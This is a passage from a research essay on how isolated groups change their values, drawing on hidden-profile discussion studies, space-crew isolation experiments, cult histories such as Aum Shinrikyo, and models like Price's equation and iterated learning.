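If p is 0.4, a fact all three judges know has a 78% chance of coming up, and a fact only one judge knows has a 40% chance. On average, the group hears about 2.4 of A's six strengths and 2.4 of A's three weaknesses, so A sounds no better than average. A judge who remembers every fact they already knew or heard ends up with an average of 3.6 strengths and three weaknesses for A. A judge who arrived preferring B could easily miss this small lead. In a group of six, a fact everyone knows would have a 95% chance of coming up, but a fact only one person knows would still have only a 40% chance.

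Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which the information needed for the best decision is split among group members, in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Larger groups typically talked longer but spent a larger share of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew.

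Longer discussions should help, since almost every fact will eventually come up, but hearing all the facts may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then had them read a discussion containing all of it. The participants still hardly ever chose the best candidate. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt attribute this to people judging new information in a way that favours their first preference, a bias that could also mislead someone deliberating alone.

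Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in group discussions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, think the main problem is that groups exchange too little information of any kind, rather than that they favour facts everyone knows. They also found that some groups failed even when nothing was wrong with how they worked together.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

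Groups find the right answer more often if their members disagree at the start. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when no member had preferred the right candidate.

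If nobody disagrees with a view, a group can ask a member to argue against it even though they agree with it. Janis recommended that at least one member play this role, called devil's advocate, and challenge the majority view as a lawyer would. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having an official argue against each proposed saint.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that pretended dissent would work. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. All of them initially favoured less than $150,000 in compensation. Nemeth's team had scripted the messages they read. In some groups everyone seemed to agree. In others one person made the same arguments for a large award,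 either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

People who faced sincere dissent went on to consider both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate instead had more thoughts in support of their own position. Nemeth thinks role-playing fails partly because people know they cannot persuade someone who is only acting a part.

A second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem to compare sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one devil's advocate believed what she was arguing and that another believed the opposite, but did not know what the third believed. Sincere dissent led participants to think of more and better solutions than any of the three did. The result is most surprising for the devil's advocate who was known to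 believe her position, because she held the same view as the sincere dissenter and used the same words. The only difference was that someone had asked her to argue.

Both experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, which may not lead to better decisions. *Uncovering hidden profiles* measured decisions and found that groups with devil's advocacy chose better than groups that simply talked, but had more personal conflict. It cautions that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. An assigned critic may therefore be better than none, but worse than someone who really disagrees.

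In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one sincere dissenter frees others to think for themselves, even if the dissenter is wrong. A closed group cannot count on having such a person. If its members' views narrow over the years, it loses its sincere dissenters and can only assign people to dissent.

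Some other remedies within the group do not require a dissenter. The leadership experiments suggest that leaders should keep their preferences to themselves at first. There is also some evidence that orderly procedures help. Esser cites a 1993 experiment in which groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. Reflection that continues until everyone agrees could have the same problem.

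### When silence changes values

Most of these experiments concern choices that a researcher can score as better or worse, such as which candidate to hire. They provide little direct evidence about whether discussion changes what people care about. But value judgments depend partly on facts. A community deciding whether to eat fish might never hear from the one member who knows how fish respond to injury.

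Groups may be especially bad at sharing facts when they discuss values. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, while others believed they could only make a judgment. When the important clues were scattered among the members, groups that thought they could solve the case were more likely to find the murderer. People often treat moral questions as matters of judgment, so they may not search as hard for what others know.

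Whether silence leads to value drift depends on what people think in private. McCauley concluded that in two of the six groupthink decisions he identified, including the Bay of Pigs, members went along in public without being persuaded. In the other four, they accepted the group's view. Members of Leana's groups tended to adopt a directive leader's solution while agreeing with it less in private. In such cases the group's decision has changed but its members' values may not have, and a secret ballot could reveal the difference. If the silence lasts for a generation, though, newcomers will have heard only the public view, and the group's values could change even if none of its founders changed their minds.

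*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers the explanation closest to value drift. It attributes both events to a "runaway norm", a group standard that escalates. For example, a group that admires toughness might come to expect more and more of it. This resembles the social comparison that can drive group polarization. The idea is plausible, but it is based on two cases, and nobody measured what Kennedy's or Nixon's advisers valued before they joined the group.

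## What changes in crews isolated for months

Psychologists asked members of several isolated crews about their values before a mission, about once a month during it, and shortly after it ended. These missions are the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on seclusion, because a crew spends months with the same few people and has clear start and end dates.

### How isolated the crews are

Many of the experiments took place at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow, where volunteers live in sealed chambers and simulate a flight to Mars or the Moon. Other crews lived on the International Space Station (ISS) or spent the winter at an Antarctic base.

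| Setting | Crew | Duration | Contact with the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-105, Moscow, 2009 | 6 men | 105 days | Live contact with mission control until day 70, then a 20-minute delay each way |
| Mars-500, Moscow, 2010–2011 | 6 men | 520 days | Delayed messages for part of the mission |
| SIRIUS-19, Moscow, 2019 | 3 women and 3 men | 120 days | Phone calls in the first and last 10 days, otherwise a 5-minute delay each way |
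| SIRIUS-21, Moscow, from 2021 | 6, then 5 after day 32 | 240 days | Delay of up to 5 minutes each way |
| ISS, 2013–2019 | Usually 6 | 168–215 days for the astronauts studied | Daily contact with mission control; half the crew changes about every three months |
| British Antarctic station, 2018 | 26 | Several months | No travel in or out during winter |

None of these crews was completely cut off from outside input. The French and German members of Mars-105 watched clips from television news every day, and the Russians received written news three times a week. The crews also had jobs to do, and nobody asked them to reconsider their values, so any change in those values was a side effect of how they lived.

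### What happened to their values

Most of the measurements use a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into ten types, including power, hedonism (pleasure for oneself), self-direction (independent thought and action), benevolence (care for the people one sees often) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Respondents read descriptions of 21 people, such as someone who wants to be rich, and rate on a six-point scale how much they resemble each one. Researchers then compare each answer with that respondent's average. A score therefore shows how much a value matters relative to the others, and if some scores rise, others have to fall.

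*Personal values and crew compatibility* (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011) reports the Mars-105 crew's answers to the questionnaire. Benevolence, universalism and achievement became less important to the crew as the mission went on, with correlations with time of −0.81, −0.85 and −0.89. These correlations show that the decline was steady but don't measure its size, since a score that fell by only a twentieth of a point every month would have a correlation of −1.

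At least one change probably had little to do with talking. Crew members who had trouble with the food came to place more importance on hedonism. The crew had a fixed diet, and two men who disliked it lost a lot of weight. After day 45 the organisers gave them different food. The two men tried to eat it away from the others, who looked at them "with hungry eyes".

The men tended to see each other as increasingly different. Sandal and colleagues had instead expected the men's values to converge, which they regarded as a possible sign of groupthink. The men also blamed more of the crew's tension on differences in hedonism, benevolence and tradition, especially in the last 35 days, when they had more freedom to plan their own work.

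The 520-day crew answered the same questions. Sandal and Bye (2015), in *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars*, found that benevolence, tradition and stimulation became less important to the men and self-direction became more important. Benevolence also fell among the Mars-105 crew on the shorter mission, but their tradition and stimulation tended to rise and their self-direction to fall. With six measurements, those trends could easily be chance. Benevolence is therefore the best candidate for a common shift. The other differences are poor evidence that isolated crews' values drift in different directions, because the two crews were different men who started with different values.

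It is less clear whether the 520-day crew's values converged. Sandal, in *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, set out to test whether its members saw their values converging, as in the earlier study. The men reportedly became more alike and more reluctant to express negative feelings about each other. But Sandal and Bye concluded from the changes in values and growing tension over benevolence that the crew became less cohesive. Both could be true, since the six men could have become more alike by each coming to value independence more, without growing closer.

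The newest measurements come from real spaceflight. Sandal and Smith (2026), in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, followed twelve male astronauts. Benevolence fell during the first half of the mission and then recovered. Power and hedonism rose and later declined. If t counts the measurements, from 1 before launch to 9 after landing, the fitted curve for benevolence is

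b(t) = constant − 0.21t + 0.02t²

Benevolence reaches its lowest point at t = 0.21 ÷ (2 × 0.02), or about 5, the middle of the mission. Allowing for rounding in the coefficients, it falls by between a quarter and half a point on the six-point scale, a noticeable but small change. For comparison, the standard deviation of the benevolence scores, a measure of how widely they varied, was 0.59.

Most of the changes did not last. A week or so after landing, the astronauts ranked their values much as they had before launch, with universalism, benevolence and tradition at the top. The exception was power, which includes social recognition and had moved up from last place. Benevolence was lowest at about the time three new crew members replaced three others and the station changed commanders. Sandal and Smith suggest that the astronauts may have been adjusting to the new group, in which people had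 to work out who would lead. If so, the drop in benevolence would be a reaction to newcomers rather than an effect of isolation.

In an earlier study, Peter Suedfeld and his colleagues counted references to values in the memoirs, interviews and oral histories of 125 astronauts. The astronauts referred more to universalism, spirituality and power after returning. The increase in references to power agrees with the questionnaires, but the increase for universalism does not. Sandal and Smith point out that the memoirs may describe a flight from long ago, while they gave their own questionnaire 7 to 10 days after landing. Values could also take years to change. But a memoir is a weak record of private values, because an astronaut writing for the public has reasons to emphasise the unity of humankind.

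### Adjustment and psychological hibernation

These changes in questionnaire answers may be temporary responses to hard conditions. People often give less weight to values they cannot act on, and a crew member who shares a few rooms with the same five people may just want more privacy. He could say that caring for others matters less to him and still care as much as before once he gets home.

People may also become less responsive in general. Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018) studied 27 people in two winter crews at Concordia, a French and Italian station in Antarctica. Around midwinter, the crews used most ways of coping with stress less, including active problem solving and avoidance. The researchers suggested that the crews had entered "psychological hibernation", in which people save effort until conditions improve.

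The idea that isolated crews go into a kind of hibernation to conserve energy fits the 520-day mission fairly well. Stimulation became less important to the crew, and several men reported low mood and a lack of energy in the last quarter. The idea fits the space station results less well. Benevolence recovered, as one would expect if people were coming out of hibernation, but interest in power also rose, which is unlikely in people who are conserving energy.

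Measuring people again several months after their return would help separate these explanations from value drift, meaning a lasting change in what people care about, because hibernation and adjustment should disappear once conditions return to normal. The astronauts' last questionnaire came too early to show this for power as a value, since returning astronauts get a lot of public attention in the first week.

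### Telling mission control less

Crews also change how they deal with outsiders. Vadim Gushin, a researcher at the Moscow institute, and his colleagues found that isolated crews gradually talk to mission control about fewer things and filter what they report. The researchers called this psychological closing. Crew members also come to prefer some people on the ground and treat others as opponents.

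In the SIRIUS-19 isolation experiment, the crew contacted mission control less as time went on. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports 320 phone conversations in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in total. In the last ten days, when the crew could use the phone again, there were 34, lasting 1 hour and 17 minutes. The average call was about two minutes long in both periods. The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to fewer than 120 a week at the end, and they mentioned problems and requests less often. Contact picked up again only around the simulated Moon landing.

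The simplest explanation is that the crew had learned to run the equipment and so had fewer questions, and Supolkina and colleagues accept that this was part of the reason. But they also describe a more worrying pattern in Mars-500. The crew increasingly made decisions using its own knowledge, values and priorities, and told mission control less about its needs. With less information, mission control gave less useful advice. Because messages took a long time to arrive, each side also had to guess what the other thought, and trust declined. This process can reinforce itself, because a crew that receives worse advice has more reason to ignore the next message.

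Tension within the crew can make this worse. Nick Kanas, a psychiatrist who studied crews on the ISS and the earlier Russian station Mir, found evidence that crews displace tension onto mission control. It is safer to be angry with someone on the ground than with a crewmate. The ground staff may also deserve some of the anger. *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* (Supolkina, Shved and colleagues, 2023) reports on 15 cosmonauts' conversations with mission control. Statements expressing negative emotion were five times as common on days with a heavy workload. In interviews after their flights, some crew members described the support from the ground as overprotective and controlling, and said they sometimes avoided scheduled conversations. The Mars-105 crew also complained that mission control gave orders without explaining them, and most of its members were glad when contact became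 less frequent.

Closing and displacement both weaken an outside anchor, though neither is value drift in itself. An outside anchor is something that checks or corrects the group and that the group cannot change. Mission control can correct a mistake only if the crew reports what it is doing and takes the answer seriously. These crews became less open with people who shared their goals and were trying to help them.

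A crew that closes itself off from outsiders does not necessarily become more united. By the end of SIRIUS-19, men and women communicated with mission control in more similar ways, and crew members described each other as more like themselves. Group cohesion, measured by whom members would choose to work with, rose from 0.56 to 0.67. But when measured by whom they would choose to spend leisure time with, it fell from 0.78 to 0.56, and some members became isolated towards the end.

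### The limits of small crews

All these findings come from very few people, and for many purposes a crew of six is only one observation. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (2019), a systematic review, found only eleven sources with data on at least five teams. Its estimates for isolated teams are often too imprecise to show even the direction of an effect. In one set of Antarctic stations, for example, the correlation between cohesion and performance could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.46 to 0.28. Reports of conflict showed no consistent trend over time.

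Most of the studies also lack a comparison group, and six colleagues in an ordinary office might also come to value benevolence less over a year, or call their head office less often. *A tale of three teams* is an exception. It followed the SIRIUS-21 crew and two similar teams that were not isolated for eight months. Members of the isolated crew both motivated and hindered each other more than members of the other teams did. After one member left on day 32, the crew split into subgroups that lasted until the end. The comparison makes it more likely that isolation intensified relationships, for better and worse, but with only one isolated crew, we can't tell how much of the difference came from losing a member. We also can't tell from it whether the crew's values changed.

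Space agencies choose crew members partly for their ability to cope with isolation, and the SIRIUS selection process made it unlikely that very anxious people would take part. An ordinary group might change more. Crews also endure confinement, monotony and poor sleep, and those in Antarctica endure months of darkness. A community that reflects in comfort might avoid many of these problems, and perhaps many of the changes seen in crews.

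### An accent forming in Antarctica

The clearest measurement of a group norm changing in isolation concerns accents. Harrington, Gubian and colleagues (2019), in *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter*, recorded 11 of the 26 people spending the winter at a British station. They made the first set of recordings in England, when the participants had hardly met, and four more in Antarctica, about six weeks apart. Each time, the participants read a list of words aloud and the researchers measured the frequencies of the vowels, which are harder to distort than answers about one's values.

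The group began to pronounce the vowel in words such as "code" and "flow" further forward in the mouth. Participants also became more alike in how they pronounced this vowel and those in "food" and "feud". Those who started furthest from the group's average generally moved most towards it, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.84. Some of this convergence could be regression to the mean, since there was only one recording session before departure.

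Harrington and colleagues also built a computer model of how the accent might form. It has eleven simulated speakers, and each starts with one participant's recordings from before the trip, up to five for each word. The model then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a speaker, a listener and a word at random.
2. The speaker produces a new version of the word, drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the speaker's stored versions.
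3. The listener stores the new version, but only if it sounds more like the intended vowel than like any other.
4. If the listener has stored it, the listener deletes the least typical version of that word, so the number in memory stays the same.

If the listener has five versions of a word, and a vowel's position is a single number, replacing a version at position r with one at position s moves the listener's average by (s − r)/5. Each conversation changes little, but after 5,000 of them the simulated speakers sound much more alike, even though the model doesn't include status, liking or a desire to belong.

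The model predicted the direction of the real changes better than chance, using only recordings from before the winter. It exaggerated the group's shift in two of the vowels, possibly because it represents a much longer period of isolation. Its success suggests that people may begin to form a shared accent just by hearing each other and unconsciously adjusting their speech. But Harrington and colleagues do not rule out social motives, and they warn that two unusual speakers strongly influenced the results. One was a native German speaker whose English may simply have improved. The study also had no comparison group of people who stayed at home.

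Accents are a simpler case than values because people rarely have reasons for preferring one vowel to another, so a change in accent is unlikely to come from a good argument. It is unclear whether people absorb values the way they absorb accents. If they do, a crew's values should become more alike over time. That may have happened in the 520-day crew, but the men of Mars-105 thought theirs were growing further apart.

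## Why some secluded communities radicalise and others stay the same

A community can become more extreme even if none of its members change their minds. Suppose ten people in a religious community differ over how strict it should be, with one person at each point on a scale from 1 (mild) to 10 (severe). Their mean is 5.5. If the three mildest members find the community too strict and leave, its mean rises to 7, although the views of the remaining seven haven't changed.

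Discussion experiments miss this because the same people stay in the room from beginning to end. An equation published by the geneticist George Price in 1970 separates a change in membership from a change of mind:

change in the mean = Cov(f, z) + E(f Δz)

Here z is a member's view, Δz is the change in it, and f is the member's weight in the later group, scaled so that the weights average 1. In the example, f is 0 for the three who left and 10/7 for the seven who stayed. The covariance Cov(f, z) measures the extent to which people with severe views were more likely to stay, and equals 7 − 5.5 = 1.5. The average E(f Δz) measures changes of mind among those who stayed, and is zero.

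Departures can cause more departures. Suppose a group has ten members whose strictness ranges from 1 to 10, one at each point, and members leave whenever the mean is at least 2.5 points above their own view. The members at 1, 2 and 3 leave first, which raises the mean to 7. The member at 4 then leaves, followed by the one at 5. The process stops with five people and a mean of 8. Those five now hear fewer arguments for leniency, so group polarization may make them even stricter.

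Selective exit does not always make a group more extreme. If a community has ten members, one at each severity score from 1 to 10, and it loses its two mildest and expels its two most severe, the remaining six range from 3 to 8. The range is narrower, but the mean is still 5.5.

Many communities require members to give up property, follow a strict diet or spend hours in ritual, and these demands affect who joins and who stays. Sosis (2003), in *Why aren't we all Hutterites?*, builds on William Irons's theory that religious rituals are signs of commitment that are hard to fake. Suppose membership is worth 10 units to anyone, and a ritual is a burden of 6 units to a believer and 12 to a sceptic, who finds it pointless. The believer joins and the sceptic does not. If the burdens were halved, both would join, and if they were doubled, neither would. A demand of the right size keeps out people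 who want the benefits without the commitment, but it also keeps out sincere dissenters who might have noticed the group's mistakes.

### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known study of how a committed group responds when events prove it wrong. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither came. Early that morning Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

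*When Prophecy Fails* reports that committed believers kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He argued that winning converts would make the failed belief easier to keep.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes this account using Festinger's newly unsealed papers. Martin's followers had been seeking converts for months by writing to editors, planning a book and pressuring visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, the group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings do not defend the prophecy.

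The group was also less closed than it seemed. The researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of its members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. One observer invented a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation. Martin also regarded Riecken as spiritually exalted. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out, then came back and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after he returned and said this. The most famous example of a group explaining away its failure therefore depended partly on an outsider.

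Kelly says that Martin recanted, but Martin's remark to the magazine sounds at least as much like a reinterpretation. Her follower Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened afterward, and that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks. The group and its prophecy did not last, but its most committed members seem to have kept the wider beliefs behind the prophecy. Several others had left before the final deadline, so those who remained that morning were already a selected group.

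### How Aum Shinrikyo came to justify killing

Shoko Asahara founded the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo in 1984 as a yoga and meditation circle with fifteen followers. He came to teach that the world faced catastrophe by the end of the century, but that enough enlightened people could prevent it. Fair Observer puts his target at 30,000. From 1987 the most committed followers left their families, and they later moved into communes, where they fasted and performed severe austerities. These demands produced a zealous core, but they put most people off and many who joined soon left, which made the target unreachable. Aum had perhaps 10,000 members in Japan at its peak, but only about 1,100 had renounced the world by 1995, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

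In autumn 1988 Asahara, frustrated by slow progress, began having reluctant disciples beaten. A follower died during austerities, and the leaders hid the death to protect the mission. Early in 1989 Shuji Taguchi, who had helped with the cover-up, decided to leave and tell the public, and members killed him on Asahara's orders.

Asahara justified the murder by changing the doctrine of *poa*, which had meant a ritual that helps a dead person towards a better rebirth. He extended it to killing people before they could acquire more bad karma, so that the killers could think they were saving the victim. In November 1989 members killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer investigating Aum, along with his wife and infant son. One of the killers, a doctor, later said he had felt elated at being chosen.

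Aum's candidates all lost badly in the parliamentary election of February 1990. Asahara blamed a conspiracy and soon taught that only his followers could be saved. Members began making biological and chemical weapons, and they kidnapped people who tried to leave. In March 1995, when a police raid was imminent, they released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice.

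Few historical cases fit the definition of value drift better than Aum. The yoga students of 1984 would surely have rejected mass murder, and Asahara devised the reasons for killing in response to a crisis that he and his disciples had created. Aum's members knew about the lost election and the hostile press, but Asahara taught them to see both as persecution, so lack of information was not the main problem. Fair Observer gives more weight to opposition from families and neighbours than the World Religions and Spirituality Project does, but the order of events favours internal causes, since the beatings and the first death came before any serious outside pressure.

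It is also unclear how far most members' values changed. Even many senior members seem not to have known the extent of the weapons programme. Between 80 and 90 percent of members left after the police exposed Aum's crimes. The doubters Aum had forced to stay had not made the group more moderate, because they could not safely object.

### Secluded reasoning among rationalists

The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on thinking more clearly, yet several small groups within it came to hold very strange beliefs. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), by Ozy Brennan, draws on interviews with ten people connected to such groups. Brennan is a rationalist and knows some of them well.

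One of the groups, Leverage Research, tried to build a complete theory of human psychology. Some of its researchers used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that seemed to pass from person to person. Over time many became convinced the occult was a real force, and rival factions fought each other with rituals. Teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed more sensible than teams that spent up to ten hours at a time examining each other's minds. It is much harder to disprove a theory about a colleague's hidden motives than to notice a cryptocurrency failing in public. The teams also kept their research secret from each other, so the healthier ones could not correct the rest.

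Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the groups' beliefs themselves caused the harm, whereas academics often treat a cult's beliefs as an excuse for its leader's control over members. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever an argument implies, even if it is unusual. If someone reasons this way from first principles and sees only people who share their premises, little stops them from acting harmfully on a mistaken premise.

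Brennan's most violent example is the Zizians, a loose group linked to six deaths. Its members followed an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, and concluded from it that they should always escalate when threatened. Brennan believes they acted on it sincerely, but the group has no former members who could confirm this. One man accused of a killing apparently had little contact with the leader beyond reading her blog, so living together in seclusion cannot have been essential.

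A leader can also control information by choosing who speaks. When someone in a group called Black Lotus objected to the leader's behaviour, he would ask several followers for their opinion and send whoever agreed with him to talk to the objector. Suppose he asks four people, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of taking his side. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/4)^4, or about 68%. So the objector would usually meet a supporter, even if most followers disagreed with the leader.

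### How the Hutterites and Amish stay much the same

The Hutterites and the Amish have kept their main commitments for centuries. Both descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who baptised only people old enough to choose. The Hutterites began sharing their property in 1528 and now live in more than 500 farming colonies, mostly on the prairies of Canada and the northern United States. The Amish separated from other Anabaptists in 1693 and number about 400,000. Both still baptise only people who ask for it, and both refuse to fight in wars.

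A fixed text probably helps a community stay the same. Members can reinterpret the text, but discussion alone will not change its words. Hutterites in Russia gave up communal property in 1819, and some of them restored it forty years later. People who had grown up with private property could read how their ancestors had lived and why. Hutterite ministers still read out sermons from the seventeenth century instead of writing new ones.

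The Amish rely on a set of rules called the *Ordnung*, which is largely unwritten and differs between church districts. Members reaffirm it before communion, usually twice a year. The rules change over time, and many Amish now work in shops and factories instead of on farms. But members still do not own cars, and neighbours can easily see if someone buys one.

The way a community divides also affects whether it radicalises. When a Hutterite colony grows to about 150 people, it buys land for a second colony. Traditionally, it makes two balanced lists of families and draws lots to decide which list moves. If ten members with views from 1 to 10 split by conviction, the two new groups have means of 3 and 8. If every second person on the scale moves instead, the means are 5 and 6, and neither colony starts out much more extreme than the old one.

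The Amish split in the 1860s over how much change to accept. Most of those open to change eventually joined the Mennonites, another Anabaptist church, and today's Old Order Amish descend mainly from the stricter minority. Some of their apparent constancy therefore comes from selective exit, because many of the families that changed are no longer Amish.

In each generation, young Amish decide whether to be baptised, usually in their late teens or early twenties, and roughly 85 percent or more join. Those who don't would probably have pressed for change, so, as in the example of the ten members, their departure should make the community stricter each time. This may not happen because nearly all new members are born into the community, which gives each generation a fresh range of temperaments, and because some of the strictest members also leave, as the Swartzentruber Amish did in Ohio in the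 1910s. High retention doesn't prove that members agree, since leaving can be hard. Amish schooling normally ends after eighth grade, Hutterites who leave have no claim to a share of the colony's property, and baptised Amish who leave face shunning.

Trade provides a limited check from outside. A colony with a bad method of raising pigs will lose money, even if its members all believe the method is good. Trade does not show whether pacifism is right, but it does bring members into regular contact with people who think differently. Some writers argue that AI could make seclusion much easier by providing tutors, entertainment and filters for unwelcome ideas. If AI also supported the community economically, its members might not need to deal with outsiders at all.

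It is hard to say which of these safeguards matters most, because the two traditions share an origin and both have several of them. Both also set out to preserve a way of life. A group that wanted to re-examine its values could not copy all their methods, because fixing the answers in advance would prevent any real re-examination.

### Which groups get studied

Researchers study Aum because it killed people and the Hutterites because they lasted. Suppose that out of 1,000 secluded groups, 10 turn violent, 90 survive for a century and 900 quietly dissolve. A scholar who compares ten violent groups with ten long-lived ones could easily conclude that seclusion leads to either violence or longevity, when most groups simply dissolve. A list of violent groups also can't show what made them violent, because even if all ten had charismatic leaders, most of the 900 that dissolved may have had them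 too.

Kelly finds a similar bias in research on failed prophecies, where surviving groups are easier to find than vanished ones. An influential 1985 review by J. Gordon Melton gave five examples of groups surviving a failed prophecy. According to Kelly, two of them disintegrated immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

A sample is more informative when it includes communities that failed. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, collected records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but this was not true of secular communes. This suggests that sacrifice helps hold a group together only when members have a belief that gives it a purpose. The direction of causation is less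 certain, since communes that lasted longer had more time to add rules and leave records of them.

Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other factors. A commune's size, age and land ownership mattered. The two studies do not strictly conflict, because Bader and colleagues tested the effect of religion, not of costly demands. Neither study measured values, and a commune can survive by abandoning its founders' beliefs.

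### Skills lost in isolation

A group that never radicalises may still lose knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago.

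Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that isolation caused such losses by leaving too few people to learn from. In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α. The copies also vary, by an amount β, so a lucky learner sometimes surpasses the expert, and the next generation copies that learner. The best of many attempts is likely to be better than the best of a few. Henrich derives the average change in skill per generation from Price's equation:

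change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). An easy skill with α/β = 7 needs about 620 learners, while a harder one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,550. Suppose isolation reduces the number of learners from 5,000 to 800, which is Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania. The easy skill keeps improving, but the harder one declines. This matches part of the record, since Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared.

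The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that Tasmanian tools suited the island, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment and way of life than on population size. Henrich defended the model against Read in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). His best evidence against an environmental explanation is his earlier comparison of Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. The people there lived in a similar or harsher climate but had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

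Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only a parent, or whatever most others do, skill is not linked to population size. Henrich had allowed for some learning from parents and found that it slows the change without moving the threshold, but this holds only if people also copy the best at least sometimes. Vaesen and colleagues add that a shrinking population could practise more to make up for lost experts, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not fit the model's predictions. Population size may still matter in some conditions, but Tasmania is weak evidence for a general law.

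Henrich's model concerns skills, and nobody has shown that it applies to values. If it does, a small closed community might keep its simple rules but lose its more difficult habits of thought. A child can learn a rule against owning cars from almost anyone, but learning to weigh a new moral argument fairly is much harder to do by imitation, and a community might not notice that it had lost this ability.

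## What happens mathematically when beliefs are copied without new evidence

Henrich's model of lost skills in Tasmania assumes that learners copy the most skilled person. With beliefs and values, it is often unclear who the expert is, and people learn from whatever the previous generation says and does. Two simple models, whose mathematics is the same for people and machines, show what this can do to a closed group. In iterated learning, people interpret what they hear based on what they already expect, and the group's beliefs move towards those expectations. In random drift, people copy without any prior expectations, but from a limited number of examples, so some views disappear by chance.

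### Beliefs that move towards a built-in leaning

Iterated learning comes from research on how languages change. Children learn to speak from adults who learned the same way, so each generation's speech is the next generation's evidence. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what such a chain converges to if every learner follows Bayes' rule.

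A learner who follows this rule starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data. The prior includes anything that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others, such as a limited memory or experience in other areas, so it need not be innate. After seeing data, the learner raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers the rest. These updated probabilities are the posterior. The learner then adopts one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, so someone who thinks a hypothesis is 70% likely adopts it 70% of the time. People often choose this way in experiments.

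Under these conditions the chain converges to the learners' prior, wherever it starts. To see why, write p(h) for the prior probability of hypothesis h, and suppose that the previous learner holds each hypothesis with exactly this probability. That learner then produces data d with some overall probability p(d). By Bayes' rule, the next learner adopts h with probability p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) ÷ p(d). Adding up over all the data the next learner might see gives

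Σ p(h | d) p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

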